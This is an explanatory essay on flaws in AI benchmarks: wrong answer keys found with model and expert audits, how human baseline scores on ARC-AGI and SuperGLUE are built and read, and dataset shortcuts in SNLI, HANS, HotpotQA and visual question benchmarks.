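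Disagreement between models and the key identified wrong keys much more reliably on MMLU than in cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 of the benchmark's questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. General knowledge may be easier for models than the details of software vulnerabilities. In either subject, a flag is only a reason to check the key, and most of the flags in cybersecurity were wrong.

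Models can also examine a task directly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software set-up to check for contradictions. The makers of ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 faults that BenchGuard found in the benchmark's 102 data-analysis tasks. Nine subject experts had helped to review those tasks before release.

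The instructions for one of the faulty tasks require a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading program searches the list for the name "Foscarnet". The instructions and the program each look reasonable on their own. Tu and colleagues suggest that task writers miss such faults because they know their own solution too well to notice what the instructions leave out.

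BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provided a more independent test. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks without BenchGuard's help, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. All five also found a problem that the experts had missed: one reference solution discards two samples, which the instructions don't mention.

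Running the five models on the 50 tasks cost less than $15. They produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor points, so a person still had to sort them. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to review the 272 findings that didn't match an expert revision, and concluded that these contained five more faults that were likely real.

Medical benchmarks need more expensive reviewers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as one for the risk of bleeding. To produce the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes and a program calculated each score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 answers in the benchmark's test set in three stages.

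First, five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each answer and how it was derived. At least four copies objected to 26.6 percent of the answers. Next, five copies recalculated every answer from the patient's notes without seeing the original answer. They agreed closely enough to produce a new answer for 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5 percent. For another 66, the copies concluded that the notes did not support any score. These 286 questions make up 27.3 percent of the test set.

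Finally, three physicians calculated the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, with one physician per question, usually without seeing the old or new answer. Their answers matched 37 of the new answers (74 percent) and 10 of the old ones (20 percent).

The physicians' results strongly suggest that the new answers are better, but also that the 27.3 percent figure is uncertain. If the old answers were wrong in 80 percent of all 286 disputed cases, as they were in the physicians' sample, about 22 percent of the test set would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because 160 questions have no new answer and are probably among the hardest. It could also be lower, because the physicians saw the cases with the largest disagreements.

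The physicians also rejected 13 new answers on which copies of Gemini had largely agreed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the old answers than against the new ones. Wrong answers in training data can also teach a model to make the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one to match the old answers and one to match the new. On the 50 questions with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9 percent in the last part of training, compared with 38.4 percent for the copy trained on the old ones.

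Errors are harder to confirm when the answer key records somebody's preference. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains conversations in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for choices that conflicted with those in similar conversations. They measured how much showing a model a similar example beforehand changed its confidence in each human choice, and flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined each flagged pair next to a conflicting one and identified 191 errors.

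They then asked Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs:

| Models that had to call the human choice wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 191 |
| At least two of the three | 118 |
| All three | 38 |

The models differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before overruling a person. The lowest count, which requires all three models to agree, isn't necessarily the most accurate. It leaves out real errors that one cautious model didn't flag and includes any mistakes that all three share.

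Gemini also marked the human choice as wrong in 18.4 percent of randomly selected pairs, compared with 31.5 percent of flagged ones. If Gemini was right about the random pairs, the test set contains far more than 191 errors. But it may have marked too many choices as wrong, especially since it was shown each pair beside the similar one that conflicted with it most.

Other models disagreed with the human choice on 87 to 95 percent of the pairs where all three judges had marked it wrong, compared with about 37 percent of the whole test set. Song and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect assumptions that language models share. Such agreement is weaker evidence here than in MedCalc-Bench, where a physician can calculate the score from the notes.

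### When models know more than the annotators

Using models to correct a benchmark's answer key may make the benchmark reward agreement with those models, though the approach seems sensible when the models are better at the task than the people who wrote the key.

Suppose a panel of models supplies a benchmark's answer key, and 5 percent of the answers are wrong. A model much like the panel gets 96 percent of the correctly keyed questions right and matches the key on 80 percent of the others, so it scores 95.2 percent. A better model gets 98 percent of the correctly keyed questions right but rarely makes the panel's mistakes, so it matches only 4 percent of the wrong answers and scores 93.3 percent. The benchmark would rank the better model lower, and having the panel vote again would not help anyone find out why.

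Like the revision of Humanity's Last Exam, audits that start with questions where models disagree with the answer key tend to miss errors in the key when models give the same wrong answer.

Benchmark makers can reduce both problems by using models to find possible errors and confirming them with evidence from outside the models. They should also check a random sample of questions that no model disputed. This works for MedCalc-Bench because physicians can calculate the scores themselves, but it becomes very expensive when an expert needs days for one question.

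FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, comes close to that limit. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Tier 4, the separate top level, lost 7 of its 50 problems.

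Some of these corrections may have changed only the wording, so 42 percent is not necessarily the share of wrong answers. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out an early fault of this kind, in the first public sample problem, which made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that it contained a meaningless formula, but thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense, because models had reportedly found approaches that gave roughly the right answer. Apparently nobody had reported the fault before, although the problem was public and Epoch AI had offered it as an example of the benchmark's difficulty.

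Models also produce new mathematics faster than people can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours. Mathematicians could not have checked the other 719 in that time.

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so no person or model has to judge whether the proof is correct. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement being proved is true, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Benchmark makers therefore don't need to know the answer in advance.

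*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model solves a problem only by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean. Lean checks the proof, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key, which no expert could have written for open problems. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent.

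People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when translating it into Lean, a model can disprove the statement in a few lines, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean will correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture will remain unsolved. This error is much like the missing sentence about the clocks in the ferry passage, except that here the grader's verdict on the statement it was given cannot be wrong.

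Checking a statement is usually far easier than checking a long proof, but the reviewer must understand both the mathematics and the formal language. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from an existing project, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes these 18 as fairly simple and says they passed an initial review. It also says they may contain errors, because the staff who reviewed them are not experts in Lean, the formal language used, and that Epoch AI is looking for experts to review them again.

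## What a human score on a benchmark shows

Nobody had solved any of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős when Epoch AI released it, so the benchmark has no human score. Benchmarks with easier items often report one, and claims that a model has reached "human level" are usually based on that score. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 146 gave a human baseline and 305 did not.

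### Who takes the test, and how their answers are combined

The first choice is whom to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. Such a sample would suit a test of everyday reasoning but would be of little use for a virology benchmark. On GPQA, experts scored 65 percent and skilled outsiders scored 34 percent, so the benchmark has no single human score.

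Time, pay and the number of attempts also affect a human score. A worwho earns little and has a minute per question may answer carelessly, so the score partly measures effort. With a second attempt, someone who has an even chance of success on each independent try will solve about 75 percent of the items instead of 50.

Even after everyone has finished, the benchmark's makers must still decide how to turn many people's answers into one number. Suppose five people try ten items:

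| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | 8 |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 5 |
| Dev | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 4 |
| Eva | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | 3 |

These answers support at least five "human" scores:

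| What the makers count | Human score |
|---|---|
| The average person's correct answers | 50% |
| The best person's correct answers | 80% |
| Items that a majority got right | 40% |
| Items that at least two people got right | 80% |
| Items that at least one person got right | 100% |

A model that scores 60 percent is better than the average person here and worse than Ana. The majority score is low because most of these items are hard. On easier items, a majority vote usually raises the score. If five people each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time.

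Now suppose the makers delete items 9 and 10 because only one person solved each. At least two people solved each remaining item, so the makers can truthfully report that the benchmark is 100 percent solvable by humans, even though the average person scores 57.5 percent on it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state participants' qualifications and the resources they could use. Developers must also justify any human summary statistic other than the mean or the measure they use for the model.

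### What "solvable by humans" means in ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmarks in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge.

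Two people who tested the private tasks of the first version of ARC scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024) gave the public tasks to a much broader group, with about ten online participants per task. For 98.8 percent of the tasks, at least one participant found the solution, but the average score was only 76 percent on the training tasks and 64 percent on the harder evaluation tasks. *H-ARC* concludes that human intelligence can in principle solve any ARC task. That may well be true, but the 98.8 percent combines the results of all participants, so it doesn't show that any one person could solve that many tasks.

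For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025, *ARC-AGI-2*) ran a larger test, paying 407 people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. A task remained eligible only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, so some of them could meet this rule without anyone solving the whole task. However, Chollet and colleagues report that at least two independent testers completed each task in the evaluation sets.

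When two people working separately both match a task's answer key, that is strong evidence that the task is answerable. Each answer is a grid of up to 900 cells in as many as ten colours, so they would almost never match it by luck. This check is a form of blind re-answering, which few benchmarks apply to every item.

The fact that at least two people solved each task is much weaker evidence that the tasks are easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says about nine or ten people attempted each task. Suppose ten people try each task, and only one person in ten can solve tasks of a certain kind. At least two people will succeed on 26 percent of those tasks, which will stay in the benchmark. The recorded success rate on the tasks that stay in will average 23 percent, more than twice the true rate, because the makers kept the tasks on which the testers happened to do well. If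 one person in five can solve a task, it has a 62 percent chance of staying in.

The published figures for ARC-AGI-2 therefore answer different questions:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks in the final set that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts in the final set, grouped by task |
| 66% | Attempts at single test grids in the final set that succeeded |
| 62% | Attempts at single test grids that succeeded, including tasks the makers later dropped |
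| 60% | The average human score that Epoch AI gives for the benchmark |

The 75 percent probably includes the public training tasks, many of which the makers put in that set because most people solved them easily. A typical person therefore solves most of the tasks, but far from all.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) said the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans" and that at least two of the people who tried each task had solved it. This 100 percent is the share of tasks solved, and each participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 test grids. The earlier 98 percent was one person's score on the predecessor's whole private set, so the two figures do not show that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier. Chollet and colleagues say that people could solve many of the old tasks almost instantly and that all the new ones take some deliberate thought.

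Whether a model appears to outperform humans now depends on which human score is used. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize. That is far above the average person's score, but below human performance if the human score is taken to be 100 percent.

People may fail a task because its examples fit a second rule that is just as reasonable as the intended one, so a low success rate doesn't always mean that the task is hard. Allowing two attempts reduces this problem, but the success rate alone doesn't show which tasks are ambiguous.

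### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games, called environments, that have several levels and no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. About ten people tried each environment, and the makers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This rule is stricter than the earlier one because solving part of an environment no longer counts.

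The gap between what someone can finish and what a typical person can finish is larger on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people finished each of the 25 public environments, but only 145 of the 342 plays (42 percent) ended with every level complete. Only six environments were finished by more than half of their players, and two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it. ARC Prize ranks models on the private environments, which are harder.

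These players might have done better with other incentives. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes per environment, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. They earned $5 for each success and the session length was fixed, so it made sense to give up on a hard game and try another. The makers excluded some participants who rushed through the games with little effort, but others may have given up a little too early.

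Models are scored on efficiency as well as on finishing. For each level, the program divides a human baseline by the number of actions the model took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it earns 25 percent for that level. The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count, but ARC Prize changed it to the median player's because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that nobody else could reach.

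That median covers only the people who completed the level, so the baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from only two people. Unfinished levels lower the test-taker's score. In an environment with five levels, someone who finishes three can score at most 40 percent, however efficiently they play. A score of 100 percent therefore means that a player finished every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it, and most of the people tested would score well below that.

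Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. R&D World reports that these were levels the model completed in one particular run.

The same report also gives Astra a score of 62.7 percent, from a test in which the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other test, its earlier reasoning stayed available from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model. It is hard to say which set-up matches the human test, although people did keep their memories throughout a game. Nobody can make a person forget their reasoning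 after each move, so the usual advice to test people and models "under the same conditions" doesn't settle the question.

This scoring system counts only actions, not thinking. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, and people had at most 30 minutes per environment. The scores fairly compare how many actions Astra and people need, but a comparison of time or money could come out differently.

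### "Superhuman" language understanding

Claims about language models had similar problems years earlier. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human scores on SQuAD and on SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of the SuperGLUE tasks, and the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and thirtieth on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard.

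On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 questions, or about 3 percent of the test set. People scored 89.0 percent, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points, so the sample was too small to establish that the system was better.

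Most tasks combined answers by majority vote, but one that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences used the average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on six others. On SQuAD 1.1, the researchers advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes.

Declerck and colleagues also found wrong and ambiguous answer keys. One reading question asks what affects the motion of an object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. Because the two answers mean the same thing, a careful reader will treat them alike and lose a mark on one, while a system trained on similar data may learn the annotators' habits and match the key on both. People can therefore score lower than a system because they read more carefully than the person who wrote the key.

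None of this proves that people were ahead. Declerck and colleagues say that the evidence supports neither claim and that a fair comparison would need new tests. They recommend training and paying participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers. With those answers, readers could calculate all five scores in the invented example above instead of accepting the one the makers chose. ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of all 342 plays in the public part of ARC-AGI-3.

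In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

### The same score from a different ability

Better baselines would make human and model scores comparable. But even if people solved the items by reasoning, an equal score would not show that the model also reasoned. The human results would show only that the items can be solved and that reasoning is one way to solve them.

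The main method in the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, was brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples. The best entry solved only 20 percent of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49 percent. People had solved the same tasks by noticing a rule. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the tasks might not require the kind of reasoning they wanted to measure, and designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such searches.

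Participants' occupation, programming skill and experience with mathematics or puzzles had no clear relationship with their results, which suggests that the newer tasks draw on general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. This is reasonable evidence about the participants, none of whom had practised on thousands of similar puzzles. A model may have done so, in which case the same tasks could test something else.

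Defenders of human baselines can reply that a baseline can be useful without showing how a model works. Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but at least two untrained people had finished each game, so the games were not impossible. Without the human results, the low scores might have meant only that the games were broken. For some decisions, how a model works hardly matters. An employer may care only whether a model does a job as well as the staff, which a human baseline can help show if the test items resemble the work.

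A human baseline becomes less useful once models pass it. A model that scores 95.8 percent where the average person scores 60 did better than those people on those tasks and in those conditions, but the 36-point gap does not measure how much more intelligent the model is. Some of the gap may come from people who were tired, or who moved on to earn the next $5. On other benchmarks, wrong answer keys can account for much of the remaining difference near the top of the scale.

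On ARC-AGI-2, the remaining 4.2 percent is five of the 120 tasks in the set used to rank models. At least two people gave the correct answer to each of the five, so these tasks are probably sound, and a few people can solve tasks that the model did not. Whether any one person could solve all 120 is unknown. To find out, the benchmark's makers would have to give all 120 to their strongest participants, with enough time and pay that nobody had a reason to skip a hard task.

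## Correct answers reached without the intended skill

A shortcut is a way to reach the answer in the key without the skill the question is meant to test. For example, a program uses a shortcut if it scores 100 percent on 500 ferry questions by subtracting one time from the other and then taking off 60 minutes. Human checkers easily miss shortcuts, because a shortcut doesn't make any answer wrong and may be visible only to someone who compares thousands of questions.

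### High agreement and a large shortcut in SNLI

SNLI, one of the two large inference datasets behind ChaosNLI, passed a careful human check and still contains a large shortcut. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote most of its 570,152 sentence pairs, according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and for each caption they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The caption became the premise, and the three sentences became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively.

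Four more workers then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, including the whole test set. Each of these pairs therefore had five labels, counting the writer's own.

Three years later, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing.

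| Measure | SNLI |
|---|---|
| Pairs on which at least three of the five labels matched | 98% |
| Pairs on which all five labels matched | 58.3% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.70 |
| Test accuracy from always choosing the most common label | 34.3% |
| Test accuracy of the classifier that received only hypotheses | 67.0% |

The workers' writing habits explain how the same data can produce all these figures. To write something definitely true, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. To write something false, they used a negative or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their example turned a caption about two dogs in a field into "There are animals outdoors".

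None of this makes an item's label wrong. If a caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, the hypothesis that she is not taking money for them does contradict it, and a careful annotator will say so. The annotator has no reason to consider how often the word "not" appears in other contradictions. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) note more generally in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people consider examples one at a time, while models can pick up patterns that recur across a dataset. Ten more annotators per pair would have made the labels more certain without lowering the classifier's score.

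Gururangan and colleagues also tested three strong models that received both sentences. The best model correctly labeled 93.4 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, but only 72.7 percent of the others. Their conclusion that such models rely heavily on the workers' habits is plausible, but items without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7 percent is far better than guessing among three labels.

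### Word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested more directly whether models use a shortcut. They suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule usually gives the right answer in the MNLI training set, where 2,158 examples with this overlap fit the rule and 261 contradict it.

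HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs.

| Rule: a premise implies | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
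| Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The four models tested included BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 84 percent on MNLI. All four were almost always right where the rules give the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent where the rules fail. If the sentences had merely been too hard for the models, they would have scored closer to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

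HANS tests whether models judge that one sentence entails another by using shortcuts, such as checking whether the two share words. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the examples and the wrong answer on the other half. On a sample of HANS, three linguists scored 97 percent and crowd workers scored 76 percent. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

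Most of the models did very well on HANS after further training on MNLI plus 30,000 sentences of the kinds HANS contains. But when the researchers left some kinds out of this training, BERT got every passive sentence that implies its hypothesis wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut from the remaining examples, that passive premises never imply the hypothesis.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

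HotpotQA is meant to test whether a system can combine facts from two paragraphs. In its standard form, each question comes with the two paragraphs it was written from and eight distractors. *HotpotQA* (2018) reports a manual classification of 100 questions, most of which need at least one fact from each of the two paragraphs.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to find the animal (the bonobo) in one paragraph and its old name (the pygmy chimpanzee) in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it gives the old name, so a reader can answer without reading about the reserve.

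Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine information from two. It scored 67.1 F1, close to the 69.8 of the best system they list. They also gave graduate students 200 bridge questions without the first of the two paragraphs each question was meant to require. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for another group that had all ten paragraphs.

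They then classified 100 questions of this type, taking the distractors into account:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 needed only one because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo question.
- 26 contained more information than a reader needs, so part of the question was enough.
- 8 were ordinary one-step questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

HotpotQA could have been built carefully and still contain this shortcut. Someone who reads the bonobo question and its two paragraphs will naturally see two steps, and will notice the shortcut only by looking at the eight distractors. It is also much less useful on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The one-paragraph model scored close to chance on those questions.

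Stronger distractors had only a limited effect. When Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on similar paragraphs.

### Image searches that need only half the query

In composed image retrieval, a query pairs a reference image with text asking for a change, and the system searches a large gallery for an image that shows the result. For a query with the text "Add three more dogs", one model ranked the target image first when it had both parts, but 222nd with only the text and 610th with only the image.

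Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, checked how many queries in four benchmarks need both the image and the text. They ran eleven models on the full query, the text alone and the image alone. If any model placed the target in its top ten using only one part, they counted the query as having a shortcut. Some texts describe the target so fully that the image adds nothing. For other queries the image is enough, as when the text about a fashion item reads "Its exactly what I want and is the same product".

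| | CIRR | FashionIQ | LaSCo | CIRCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,170 | 6,003 | 30,031 | 220 |
| Solved from one part alone | 83.6% | 32.2% | 38.7% | 74.5% |
| Solved only with both parts | 6.5% | 24.4% | 6.9% | 24.1% |
| Not solved by any model | 9.9% | 43.4% | 54.5% | 1.4% |
| Remaining queries that people checked | 685 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 56 |
| Valid queries among those | 303 | 586 | 758 | 42 |

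Luck explains very little of the second row. CIRR's gallery has 21,552 images, so 22 random lists of ten would include a given target only about 1 percent of the time. The best single model solved 64.4 percent of CIRR's queries from one part, so the pooled figure of 83.6 percent measures how many queries can be solved this way rather than how many any one model solves.

Nine annotators, all co-authors or collaborators, then checked 4,741 of the queries without a known shortcut. They judged only 1,689 (35.6 percent) to be valid. The most common fault was that the query was too broad, meaning at least ten images in the gallery matched it. A system that returns a matching image other than the one marked correct gets no credit, although its answer is just as good.

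The fault rate is high partly because the filter removes items that models can solve, which leaves a higher share of faulty ones, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Extrapolating from the samples suggests that only about 7 percent of CIRR's queries, and 18 to 20 percent of those in each of the other three benchmarks, are both valid and free of a known shortcut. These estimates depend on deciding whether each query is valid, which is difficult. On 50 queries that all nine annotators labelled, Fleiss' kappa for valid or invalid was 0.456.

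Scores fell sharply on the filtered queries. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the best models on CIRR, found the target for 70.1 percent of all queries, 17.2 percent of those without a shortcut and 24.1 percent of those that were also valid. The filter removes every query that was easy for any of the eleven models from the image or the text alone, including queries on which Qwen may have used both. The 24.1 percent score may therefore understate how often Qwen combined image and text.

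### Visual questions without the image

Recent models can also answer many questions about images they are not given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on the questions from six visual benchmarks without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy.

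That figure includes answers anyone could get by guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 percent with the images and 43.9 percent without them, so it kept 67 percent of its score. Random guessing would score 20 percent. Counting only the points above that, GPT-5.1 kept about 52 percent, which is still a lot for a test of reading medical images.

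Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. Like the SNLI classifier, it could learn the habits of whoever or whatever wrote the questions. Outscoring radiologists on this benchmark therefore can't show that a model reads X-rays well.

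Other benchmarks vary widely in how well models can answer them without images. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, which covers college subjects. Sometimes the wording reveals the answer or general knowledge is enough. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed scores on three of 13 tasks but lowered others by up to 60 points. On a multiple-choice version of one task, Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without images. It is possible to write questions that need the image, since models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) scored 40 to 69 percent on its basic questions with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it.

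Researchers often pool several models in these tests too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46 percent) correctly without the image. With multiple-choice questions, pooling can exaggerate the problem. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74 to 77 percent of three benchmarks. But if three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on

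> 1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent

of the questions. Many of the deleted questions may therefore have needed the image after all. On what remained of MicroVQA, a five-option microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the filter kept only questions on which its answer without the image had been wrong, and it often gave the same answer again. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

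*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reduces the effect of lucky guesses by using a majority vote of three models. If all three guessed at random, at least two would be right on only about 10 percent of five-option questions.

### Four ways to look for shortcuts

Researchers can remove part of an item, edit it so that the answer changes, reword it, or inspect the steps of a solution. The ferry question and the program that always subtracts 60 show how these methods differ.

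| Change | Correct response | The program's response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence about the clocks | Not enough information | 90, which matches the original key |
| Put the island's clocks one hour behind instead of ahead | 210 | 90 |
| Write the times as "twenty to ten" and "ten past twelve" | 90 | None, if it looks for digits |
| Ask for the working | 150 − 60 = 90 | 150 − 60 = 90 |

**Partial-input tests** remove something that the intended method requires. Feng and colleagues describe four steps:

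1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from every training and test item.
3. Train a new model on what is left.
4. Test it on the reduced items.

If a model trained on only part of each test item clearly beats guessing, that part contains clues to the answer. With today's models, researchers often skip the training and leave out the image or the question. This test may miss some shortcuts if it tells the model that the image is missing and asks it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues gave it those instructions.

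A low score on a partial-input test doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, so that the label could be determined from the two words together but not from either alone. A model could then score 100 percent on the full items without understanding them, and no partial-input test would reveal the shortcut. Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the original data, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. For example, people in SNLI who face a camera are often smiling, so the word "camera" helps a model reject the hypothesis that a boy is crying.

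A high score is also limited evidence, because one model's success with part of the input doesn't show how another model uses all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, raised this objection and tested it with minimally edited pairs. They chose items that a simple model could get right, usually from the hypothesis alone, then kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, she is sitting on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

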